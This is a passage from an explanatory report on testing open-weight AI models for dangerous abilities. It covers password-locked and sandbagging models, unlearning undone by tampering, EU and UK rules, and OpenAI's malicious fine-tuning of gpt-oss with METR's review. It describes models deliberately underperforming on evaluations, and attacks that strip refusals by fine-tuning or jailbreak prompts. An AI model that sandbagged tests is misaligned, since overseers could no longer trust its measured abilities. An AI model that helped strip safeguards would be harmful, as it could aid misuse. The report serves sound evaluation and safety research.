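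Reliable reasoning is a stronger argument for testing the refusal-removed model, because an attacker limited to a few attempts will do better with it. The base model should be tested separately on tasks where a computer can check the answers, such as finding software flaws. With hundreds of attempts, a base model might find something that its post-trained version misses, and an evaluator who gave each model one attempt would not detect this.

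A base model is a poor choice for testing long tasks with tools, such as working through a computer network. It may fail because it cannot recover from mistakes or keep using its tools correctly, and a developer could mistake the failure for evidence that the weights are safe to publish. The model with its refusals removed, given enough turns to correct its errors, is much closer to what a capable attacker would use.

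## How hard evaluators should try to draw out a model's abilities

An evaluator can choose the right version of a model and still get a misleadingly low score. The prompts may be poor or the time limit too short, or the model may have learned in training to answer some questions badly. Researchers call the effort to overcome these obstacles elicitation, which can include better prompts, tools, repeated attempts and fine-tuning.

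Too little elicitation is hard to notice because an evaluator who sees a low score usually can't tell how high the model could have scored. Some researchers have addressed this by making models with a hidden ability whose level they already know.

### Models with a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, they imitated a much weaker model. The researchers measured each model's full ability with the password, then tried to recover that ability without it.

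Their programming model had 7 billion parameters, but without the password it wrote code like a model with 1 billion. They made similar models for mathematics, for explaining mistakes in code, and for MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

When models were fine-tuned on correct answers, a single worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives a model little to learn from. One example cannot teach a model to program, so that ability must already have been in the weights.

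When a model recovered its hidden ability in one subject, it usually recovered it in others too. For instance, a model that hid its ability in several areas of mathematics regained it in all of them after training on one. But training on subjects where the model had never hidden its ability was not very effective.

The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. When the researchers used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often fell far below their own full ability, and more examples did not close the gap. This problem could also arise in real evaluations. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic estimated some of Claude 3's dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude, which may have left part of its ability hidden.

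Fine-tuning on good examples sometimes failed to draw out the model's full ability. On the task of explaining mistakes in code, high-quality reference answers left a large performance gap, probably because the model could not imitate their style well. Examples written by the unlocked version of the same model closed the gap, but a real evaluator would not have them.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones but no examples. In one method, the model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds and trained on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming. It did worse in mathematics, because the locked model imitated a weak model that gave few correct answers to reward. The method failed completely when the locked model produced random text, because there was nothing to reward.

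Those 50 rounds add up to 32,000 answers. If the answers were biological protocols, that would be far more than any laboratory could check. An evaluator in biology therefore depends much more on expert examples. If a model ever knows more than the available experts, nobody will be able to write good enough examples.

Fine-tuning may also undo these locks so easily because the researchers added them by fine-tuning. To check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained some very small models from scratch with the lock built in. Unlocking them took two to four times as many examples, which was still a small number.

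### Removing refusals may not be enough

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues tested the same idea on a larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. "Sandbagging" means performing below one's real ability. Greenblatt and colleagues, and Felix Hofstätter and colleagues in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), had already studied how to recover abilities from password-locked models.

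One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team, which did not have the password, tried to identify the underperforming models. Prompting did not reliably bring out the hidden ability, but fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the affected test restored full performance in both models.

Training the models to stop refusing had little effect on the hidden ability. Training them on tasks where they were already doing their best also had little effect, which agrees with what Greenblatt and colleagues found for subjects in which a model had never hidden its ability.

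The failure of training against refusals matters most for open-weight models, because many developers use a refusal-removed model for their dangerous-capability tests. Such a model may answer every question but deliberately answer some of them badly. In the formula compliance × accuracy, compliance would rise to nearly 100% while accuracy stayed artificially low, and the low accuracy would look to the evaluator like a real lack of knowledge. Taylor and colleagues warn that training against refusals could even cause this problem, if it stops a model from openly refusing but leaves a tendency to give poor answers instead.

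Nobody has shown that a current open-weight model does this. The experiment had only two underperforming models, both made from the same original, and its tests had clear correct answers. Taylor and colleagues add that password locks may be easier to undo than underperformance that a model develops by itself. Still, the remedy takes little effort. After removing refusals, an evaluator can fine-tune the model on a few correct answers from the dangerous-capability test and score it on the remaining questions.

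The same fine-tuning sometimes raised the scores of models that were not hiding anything. This made it harder for the second team to identify the dishonest models, but it is not much of a problem for someone deciding whether to publish weights. An attacker gets the higher score whether the extra training revealed an old ability or taught a new one.

Researchers have since made hidden abilities harder to recover. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) studies a password-locked model that was also trained with circuit breaking, which changes the model's internal signals as well as its answers when the password is missing. The paper's method first supplies the opening words of the model's answer, which recovers part of the ability without any training. It then compares the model's internal activity with and without those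 words to find the components that may be suppressing the rest.

### Tampering as a test

Password locks are artificial, but developers do deliberately suppress dangerous knowledge. One method, unlearning, trains a finished model to perform badly on a chosen subject while keeping its other abilities. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether unlearning removes the knowledge.

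Researchers used eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct to suppress knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They saved several checkpoints from each method and added one published model, for a total of 65 models. They then attacked each model in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and six tampered with the model's weights or internal signals. They measured the results with multiple-choice biology questions, on which random guessing scores about 25%.

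| Version of Llama 3 8B Instruct | Biology score, no attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | General conversation, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

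Representation Rerouting best balanced suppressing biology knowledge with keeping other skills. An evaluator who tried only prompts would have found a top score of 28%, barely better than guessing, and could easily have concluded that the model knew almost nothing about biology. Tampering raised the score to 66%, close to the original model's 70%.

The fine-tuning attacks were also very small, using at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. A single step added more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. Only Tamper Attack Resistance held up well, but it damaged the model so badly that the model struggled to write fluently, so a developer would have little reason to publish it.

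On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed a private prompt attack that most of the researchers had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. The developer of a closed model can therefore also use tampering to anticipate the risk from prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet.

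Tampering did not always produce the highest score, though. On the original model, before any unlearning, the best prompt attack reached 75% and the best tampering attack reached 71%, so an evaluator should use both. These results all come from one fairly small model, and a larger or newer one might behave differently.

### Why no test can establish a ceiling

A test that only changes prompts underestimates the worst case for a simple mathematical reason:

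best score with the prompts tried ≤ best score with any prompt ≤ best score with any prompt and any affordable change to the weights

Each step to the right gives an attacker more options, so the best possible score cannot fall. A measured score can still be too high by luck if the test has few questions. Evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the options. If a model recognises 100,000 different tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens.

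Fine-tuning the model to simulate an attack usually gives a higher and more realistic estimate of its abilities, as it did for the unlearned models. But the estimate is still a lower bound, because the evaluator tries only a few of the changes an attacker could make.

It is hard to judge how much an evaluation could miss. According to Casper and colleagues, even ordinary fine-tuning attacks can vary in their data, number of steps and step size, and trying every combination would cost too much. Safeguards that withstand some attacks fail against others. Attackers can also remove parts of a model, merge it with another model or store its weights less precisely, and researchers have studied these changes much less than fine-tuning. Even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to Casper and colleagues, so an evaluator who tries only one recipe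 has done less than an attacker with little money could.

A shared set of attacks would prevent developers from choosing only the ones their model resists. *TamperBench* (2026) collects attacks and defences in one toolkit. It measures how readily a tampered model answers harmful requests, and it measures general performance to show whether the attack has damaged the model.

Better testing tools will still give only a lower bound on a model's abilities, not a guarantee of what it cannot do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that confident assurances about a model's worst-case risks "are not within the capabilities of established evaluation methods". It reaches this conclusion even though evaluators now test versions that do not refuse requests, give models tools and make small changes to their weights.

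Evaluators can respond by adding a safety margin, which Che and colleagues compare to designing buildings to hold several times the expected load. Open-weight models need a margin for a further reason: the evaluator usually has weeks, while attackers can keep the weights for years and use whatever fine-tuning methods and software appear in that time.

Evaluators can also overestimate what an attacker could do. A developer with a team of biologists could write far better training examples than an amateur attacker, and so measure a danger that the amateur could not create alone. This is a good reason to state whose abilities the test is meant to match, but it doesn't justify testing less, since amateurs can also download versions that experts have modified.

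### What current standards require

The most detailed official rules are in the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The UK AI Security Institute has published advice on open-weight models. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has written a sample policy for developers to adapt, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025).

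| | EU Code | UK AI Security Institute | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary, but an accepted way to comply with binding law | None | None |
| Version to test | The most advanced versions, including those with few or no safeguards | The model after adversarial fine-tuning | The most capable versions, including those with minimal safeguards |
| Fine-tuning | Named as an example; in effect necessary for open weights | Yes | "State-of-the-art" elicitation; the summary names no method |
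| Attacker budget | That of relevant misusers, with no figure | No figure | No figure in the summary |

### The EU Code in detail

Independent experts drafted the Code, which the EU published on July 10, 2025. A developer that signs it can follow it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Developers that do not sign still have to obey the Act, but must show their compliance another way. The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Google and Mistral AI. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which have all published powerful open-weight models, are not on it.

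Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. On August 24, the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the rules, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

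Under the Code, a developer cannot test only the released model. In assessments of large-scale risk, "model" generally covers the most advanced versions, corresponding versions with "limited or no safety and/or security mitigations", and versions that many people use. Evaluators must also have adequate access, including, where appropriate, to versions with "the fewest safety mitigations implemented". The Code gives a helpful-only version as an example, but adds "if it exists", so this passage alone does not require a developer to make one.

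Another passage requires enough engineering support to find and fix "model refusals which might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". Together, these rules clearly support testing a version with refusals removed. They give less support for testing a base model, which is usually not the most advanced version.

The Code requires developers to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise the risk of underestimating a model or being deceived by it. It introduces fine-tuning here with "such as", so fine-tuning is an example and not a strict requirement. But developers must also at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenarios they consider. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, so a developer that releases weights can hardly meet this requirement without fine-tuning the model itself.

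A separate rule requires developers to test safeguards under "adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)" if their case for release depends on them. Jailbreaking means using prompts to get past a model's refusals. A developer relying on an open-weight model's refusals would therefore have to show that they survive such attacks, and the experiments by Che and colleagues suggest that the refusals would not. The Code also lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the possible sources of large-scale risk.

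Developers must normally bring in independent evaluators as well, unless the model is no riskier than one that has already passed a full assessment, or the developer searches early and cannot find anyone qualified. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. That is enough time for many small fine-tuning runs, but perhaps not for a long reinforcement learning run followed by a full set of expert-graded tests.

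Many open-weight models may fall outside these rules. The safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", and the AI Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours on H100s to train gpt-oss-120b, and each H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations per second at a precision common in training. Even running at full speed throughout, the chips would have done about 7.6 × 10²⁴ calculations, so the model was probably below the threshold.

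The experts who led the drafting wanted the scope to stay narrow. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers, and urged the Commission to update the threshold as more models passed it. Updating the threshold would keep attention on the most advanced systems, but it could also exempt an open-weight model a year behind the leaders, even though its developer cannot monitor or withdraw it.

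### Advice without legal force

The UK AI Security Institute is much more direct about open weights. It calls worst-case tests after adversarial fine-tuning "a crucial step for open-weight releases", and considers audits with full access to the weights and careful selection of training data the two most important ways to manage the risk. These rankings are the best guesses of its technical staff, and no developer has to follow them. The institute's separate guidance, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, says that evaluators need to test models "at the upper limit of their abilities".

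METR's sample policy, updated in November 2025, would give outside evaluators access to the most capable versions of a model, including versions with minimal safeguards, and to the model's written reasoning. METR based the policy mainly on the EU Code and a California law. It does not present the policy as its own recommendation or as sufficient to make the risks acceptable.

An earlier draft from August 2025 defines one danger level for cyberattacks as the point where "an elicited AI model" can solve half of the problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. If a model reached the draft's danger level for chemical and biological weapons, the developer would not release its weights. Under a rule like that, a developer that did a poor job of eliciting a model's abilities could release weights that a more careful developer would withhold.

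METR also publishes guidance on approximating an AI agent's full potential and checking whether a test is valid. It has outlined research that could help evaluators choose a safety margin for improvements people make after the test.

### The missing budget

Neither the EU Code's elicitation rules nor the UK AI Security Institute's advice specifies how much money, computing power or expertise a simulated attacker should have. One developer could spend $50 on fine-tuning while another spent $500,000 and hired biologists, and both could say they had matched a realistic attacker, even though their results would not be comparable.

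The Code is more specific about people who might try to steal unreleased weights, describing a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend on the operation. Developers do not have to use those figures in misuse tests, but defining the attacker similarly would make the tests much easier to compare. €1 million would pay for Morris's retraining of gpt-oss-20b more than 400 times.

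## OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss before release

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacker OpenAI had in mind when it tested gpt-oss-120b in 2025. The attacker was assumed to have strong technical skills and good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, and to be able to collect training data in a dangerous field and spend a seven-figure sum in dollars on computing power, but not to be able to train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI took the attacker's place, trained the model further with its best internal methods, and measured how capable the result was in biology and cybersecurity.

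Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $6.3 million at $3 an hour, the price assumed for Morris's much smaller run. An attacker near the top of OpenAI's seven-figure budget range could therefore rent enough chips to repeat the original training run, although that sum excludes data, staff and failed experiments. Lack of expertise is the main obstacle to this attacker training a model from scratch. Wallace and colleagues don't report the cost of their fine-tuning, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the seven-figure budget the simulation used.

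Developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, had estimated possible harm from how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that this measures only the released version. They wanted to know whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to "High" capability, a danger level in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model at that level gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get without it.

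The policy also tracks AI self-improvement, but OpenAI judged the model to be far from the High level in that category and did not expect a little more training to change that. OpenAI ran the fine-tuning only on gpt-oss-120b and left out gpt-oss-20b, the weaker model that Morris later converted.

### Why OpenAI started from a reasoning model

OpenAI started the malicious fine-tuning from a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b. This checkpoint had been through nearly all of its post-training and could already reason at length, follow instructions, browse the web and run code. Wallace and colleagues sometimes call it "base gpt-oss", meaning gpt-oss before the malicious fine-tuning, not the base model that came out of pretraining.

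Attackers would start from almost the same model as OpenAI did, because they can download only the released weights. They would also have good reason to choose it over a base model. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to reason with methods similar to those behind o3, one of its strongest models at the time, and attackers who started from a base model would have to spend much of their budget rebuilding those skills. Reinforcement learning also works only if the model sometimes succeeds, and a base model would rarely finish a long task.

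This choice also affected what the study could find. Because gpt-oss had already had extensive reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks, Wallace and colleagues expected fine-tuning to improve it in particular dangerous areas but not to change its general ability dramatically. Fine-tuning would probably not recover facts that post-training had erased. OpenAI had the original base model and could have tested it too, but the paper reports no results for it. The study is therefore good evidence about refusal-removed and capability-maximised versions of gpt-oss, but it doesn't show whether the base model could do anything they could not.

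### Removing refusals, then adding skill

In the first stage, OpenAI trained the model further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests, and refusals fell to nearly 0%. With a little adjustment, the model kept its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, so the training had not made it noticeably worse at other things.

The second stage differed by field. For biology, OpenAI trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, using biology questions from public datasets and OpenAI's own collections, some made with outside experts. Early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so OpenAI added training on that task. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of this material took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. The biology version may therefore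 be stronger than anything a novice could make alone.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player exploits a deliberately vulnerable program or file to find hidden text. The model worked in a terminal with standard security tools and could browse the web, except for sites that contained solutions.

OpenAI kept the altered weights private and described both stages only in outline to avoid giving attackers a method. This is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from repeating the experiment.

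### The biology results

OpenAI used four main biology tests. Tacit Knowledge has multiple-choice questions on practical know-how that people rarely write down. Gryphon Free Response requires long written answers about creating biological threats. In ProtocolQA, the model has to explain what went wrong in a published laboratory protocol. The task is the same in TroubleshootingBench, but the 52 protocols are ones that scientists had used themselves and that are not online. The scores below are percentages.

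| Model | Tacit Knowledge | Gryphon Free Response | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b before malicious fine-tuning | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Refusals removed, with browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Refusals removed, with browsing and extra biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
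| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| OpenAI o3, refusals removed, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human experts | 80 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

The expert scores were calculated in different ways. The 80% on Tacit Knowledge is the score of the experts' most common answers. Individual experts did worse, with an 80th-percentile score of 63%. The 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench is the 80th-percentile score among the 12 scientists who took that test.

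The Gryphon Free Response results are the study's clearest evidence against testing only the released model. Before the fine-tuning, gpt-oss scored 0.0% because it refused the questions. Once OpenAI had removed its refusals, it scored 62.5%, about three times the experts' score, without any extra training in biology. Removing refusals made little difference on the other three tests, whose questions are harmless. The four-point drop on ProtocolQA is about four questions out of 108 and could easily be chance.

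Browsing helped most on Tacit Knowledge, adding about eight points. The extra biology training, which took the most expertise to prepare, added less than five points on any test and only 0.3 on Tacit Knowledge. An attacker who only removed the refusals and connected the model to a search tool would probably have got most of the benefit. This is useful to evaluators, because the easiest part of the exercise was also the most informative.

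The fully fine-tuned model still scored below o3 on both troubleshooting tests, by 11 points on ProtocolQA and more than six on TroubleshootingBench. The two scored about the same on Gryphon Free Response. On Tacit Knowledge, the difference was too small to matter. The paper's text puts fine-tuned gpt-oss one point ahead, but its plotted scores put o3 about a point ahead, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also ranks o3 first on that test.

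OpenAI compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3 because it had already judged o3 to be below High capability. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that fine-tuned gpt-oss was also below High. The model's weakness at finding errors in protocols supported that conclusion, as did its inability to process images, which limits its use in a laboratory. The inability to process images may be the smaller obstacle, since an attacker could use another model to describe them.

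### SecureBio's tests

SecureBio also tested the fine-tuned versions on the text-only part of a virology troubleshooting test, two tests of knowledge about pathogens and molecular biology, and World-Class Biology, which covers knowledge that only a few specialists have. OpenAI included Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that apparently combined DeepSeek R1 with web search, to see how much browsing could help a rival open model.

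| Model | Virology | Human pathogens | Molecular biology | World-Class Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, refusals removed | 42.2 | 48.7 | 47.9 | 42.0 |
| The same, with browsing | 38.2 | 54.2 | 48.5 | 49.6 |
| The same, with browsing and extra biology training | 36.4 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 47.9 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 43.0 | 26.7 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 44.8 | 50.6 | 44.3 | 43.1 |
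| OpenAI o3, refusals removed, with browsing | no score | 49.0 | 47.5 | 54.8 |

The extra biology training did not help here. It slightly lowered three of the four scores, and the version that had only its refusals removed did best on virology. The virology test had only 101 questions, so a difference of six points could be noise. Still, the most heavily trained version may not always be the most dangerous, so a developer that tests only its "maximised" model could miss a higher score from a version with less training.

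Wallace and colleagues summarise these results as similar to o3's and about three to five points better than those of DeepSeek with browsing. That fits the three tests for which o3 has a score. On virology, however, the Perplexity product beat the fully fine-tuned gpt-oss by more than eight points, which reduces gpt-oss's average lead over all four tests to about one point. SecureBio also did manual testing and longer tasks, and found fine-tuned gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough than o3 overall.

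### Half the biology data, and many votes

OpenAI had tried to limit the model's knowledge of dangerous biology before the malicious fine-tuning. It used the filters it had built for GPT-4o to remove hazardous material from the pretraining data, and it cut several biology-related datasets to about half their normal size. If the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have been worse at biology than its general ability would suggest.

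To check, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that does about as well on general tests but whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. They removed o4-mini's refusals with the same training data and gave both models the biology tests. The two performed about the same, so halving the data had left gpt-oss with no visible shortfall in biology, relative to its general ability, for an attacker to make up.

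One plausible reason is that large collections of text repeat the same facts. If a fact appears in 40 documents and a developer removes half of them at random, about 20 remain. Removing all 40 would be a very different test. The comparison also involved only two models, which surely differed in other ways, and tests of troubleshooting and general biology may not depend much on the most hazardous material.

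The finding therefore applies to halving broad biology datasets, not to filtering in general. Wallace and colleagues do not report how much text the filters for hazardous material removed. They suggest that attackers may not get quick gains by training gpt-oss on more biology text, but they did not test this. They list as a limitation that restoring the filtered documents might raise the model's abilities further than reinforcement learning did. An attacker could collect such documents well within the budget they set, so their worst-case estimate has a real gap.

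OpenAI tried using more computing power on each question. Repeated voting, which takes the most common of many answers, made no real difference on Tacit Knowledge or the troubleshooting test.

Voting removes random mistakes but not consistent ones. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and splits the rest evenly among three wrong ones. With enough votes, the right answer will almost always win. But if the model gives one wrong answer 50% of the time, that answer will almost always win. The flat results suggest that gpt-oss often lacked the knowledge or consistently favored a wrong answer, and an attacker who cannot check answers in a laboratory would gain little by asking again.

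### The cybersecurity results

The cybersecurity training achieved much less. For the final test, OpenAI used professional-level capture-the-flag challenges that it had kept out of the training, and counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. The fine-tuned model did slightly better than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. It scored three percentage points below o3, according to OpenAI.

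OpenAI also used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model has to carry out a multi-step attack. It rated four as easy and one as medium. Every model, including o3, scored 0% on all five without help. The paper implies that some models had some success when given hints, while the model card reports no success even with hints. The unaided result is the same in both, and it is the relevant one for an autonomous attack.

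Wallace and colleagues give a convincing explanation for the small improvement. Most of the gains in biology had come from removing refusals and adding web search, and neither helped in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused a task in these tests. Even after training, 74% of the time the model made no attempt to browse, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. It usually failed because it wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, ignored hints, or dropped a promising approach too early.

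These are weaknesses in long tasks generally, and gpt-oss had already had a lot of training in such tasks, so a few hundred security challenges were unlikely to fix them. Because the weaknesses are general, the result could also change quickly without further training if someone built software that tracks the model's progress and divides the work among several copies of it. Other researchers had already found such software helpful, and OpenAI acknowledges in the paper that its own set-up was fairly basic.

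OpenAI tried several other ways to raise the score. It trained the model on successful solutions by an early version of o3, and it had the model propose several next steps and choose the best. None of these added more than four percentage points.

Simply trying again was more promising. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the results to estimate how many attempts the model would need:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

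Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, k is the number of attempts, and α accounts for similarity between attempts. Attempts are independent when α is 1, but a lower α means the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so extra attempts help less. With a hypothetical p of 5%, 100 attempts would give a 99% chance of success when α is 1, but only 40% when α is 0.5.

The fitted curve suggested that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set. OpenAI calls this extrapolation naive. But a well-funded group could easily make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, so the fact that gpt-oss scored below o3 at 12 attempts is less reassuring for such attacks than for attacks on live networks.

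### How much the release added

OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight than in its earlier releases because it could not withdraw the model or add safeguards later. On OpenAI's four main tests, the fully fine-tuned gpt-oss beat the best rival open model by about one point on Tacit Knowledge, four on ProtocolQA and seven on TroubleshootingBench, but trailed the best rival by five points on Gryphon Free Response. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to what open models could do in biology but would not substantially advance it.

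The comparison was unequal because OpenAI had fine-tuned gpt-oss for biology and taught it to browse, but tested DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking as their developers had published them. OpenAI got past these models' refusals by using special prompts and discarding refused answers, but it did not maliciously fine-tune them or, on these four tests, give them web access.

The rivals did not get the same treatment, so the comparison makes them look weaker than an attacker could make them and exaggerates the marginal risk of gpt-oss. A gain of just over one point would have been enough for Kimi K2 to erase gpt-oss's lead on Tacit Knowledge, where gpt-oss gained almost eight. The unequal treatment doesn't explain gpt-oss's lead on TroubleshootingBench as easily. The whole process raised gpt-oss's score there by less than three points, and a similar gain would have left every rival behind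 it. Even the original gpt-oss beat them by a statistically significant margin.

The unequal treatment therefore supports OpenAI's conclusion about this one release, but it also suggests that the table understates the danger of the open models already in circulation. If OpenAI failed to draw out the full ability of gpt-oss, however, it underestimated both the absolute risk and the marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues expect that most differences in set-up favoured gpt-oss, but they could not measure the net effect.

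Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to use. The weights of gpt-oss-120b fit on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Running or fine-tuning Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, takes far more hardware. If two models have equal scores, the smaller one can add more risk because more people can run and alter it. However, without web access, gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers to 78% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA, so a novice would have trouble knowing which of its statements to trust. The paper lists ease of use and false statements as possible influences on marginal risk but does not include either in its estimate.

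The same weights would also have looked riskier if OpenAI had published them a month or two earlier. SecureBio had compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss only with DeepSeek R1, then the most capable open model for the purpose, and found it generally better than R1. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still working on the study, and OpenAI's follow-up tests found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues therefore advised developers to consider absolute risk too, since small increases can add up over a series of releases.

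*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* stated in August 2025 that its findings had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. The abstract of the 2026 conference version no longer mentions the decision and concludes only that the new harm from the release is limited.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to comment on its method before it ran the final experiments. METR received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and records of tests on a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini, on which OpenAI had first tried the method. The reviewers could also question the researchers in a one-hour meeting. OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the overall abilities of gpt-oss or judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

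METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, because o3 had beaten the expert score on the other three biology tests in use at the time, and ProtocolQA looked like the only one keeping it below High. An error in that test could have changed the classification, and an early version turned out to overestimate performance. OpenAI corrected the test and reran it on all the models. It also added the practice at finding errors in protocols and published TroubleshootingBench, on which o3 also scores below the experts.

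The two organisations count the results differently. METR reports that OpenAI claimed to have adopted nine of its 17 recommendations, but the numbers in METR's own table add up to eight:

| Type of recommendation | Made | Adopted, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

In the published model card, OpenAI gives no separate figure for METR but states that it acted on 11 of 22 recommendations from all the reviewers, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent. METR considered five of its own six urgent requests fulfilled. Of the nine recommendations that METR did not count as adopted, four were for additional tests.

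One of the urgent suggestions OpenAI turned down was to let the model make several attempts in every test and pick the best one. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected it to help little in the rest. A reviewer also suggested dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because it represents real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, and the study would have been much weaker without it, because even the fine-tuned model was furthest from the experts on that test.

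OpenAI only partly met METR's sixth urgent request, which was for clear criteria for calling a model High. It has published expert scores for individual tests, but not how many of those scores a model must beat to be called High, a decision it described as a "holistic process". When METR raised this again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them, the reasons for them, or how it had registered them. This weakens the study's central conclusion, because readers can see that fine-tuned gpt-oss generally scored below o3 but cannot check that o3 was itself below High, or by how much.

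METR also asked what OpenAI was assuming about attackers with few resources. OpenAI answered with its threat model, which assumes a seven-figure budget and so doesn't describe such attackers. The paper has no separate estimate for someone with, say, $10,000, though the scores after refusal removal alone are a useful hint.

OpenAI also excluded attackers whose resources exceed the limit in its threat model. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for honest purposes and then publishes the new weights, which others could modify further. No one in this example has to be both rich and malicious, because the company pays for the training that adds the skill and an attacker needs very little money to remove any remaining refusals.

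The study also simulated a narrow range of attacks. Tse and colleagues want worst-case tests to cover everything someone could do to the weights, including merging models, removing parts of them and editing the weights directly. OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning. This was probably the most effective choice for improving a reasoning model, but some combination of methods might have worked better.

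METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its review to OpenAI for approval before publishing it. METR says this did not alter its conclusions, but it did make one material change at OpenAI's request. Its discussion of the criteria for High capability had originally referred to differences between the early draft and the published paper, and OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it considers its drafts confidential. METR still published its criticism of the missing thresholds, which is to its credit and to some extent OpenAI's. But the deleted passage concerned the point METR was least satisfied with, and readers cannot judge how much it mattered.

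### How dated the comparison with o3 is

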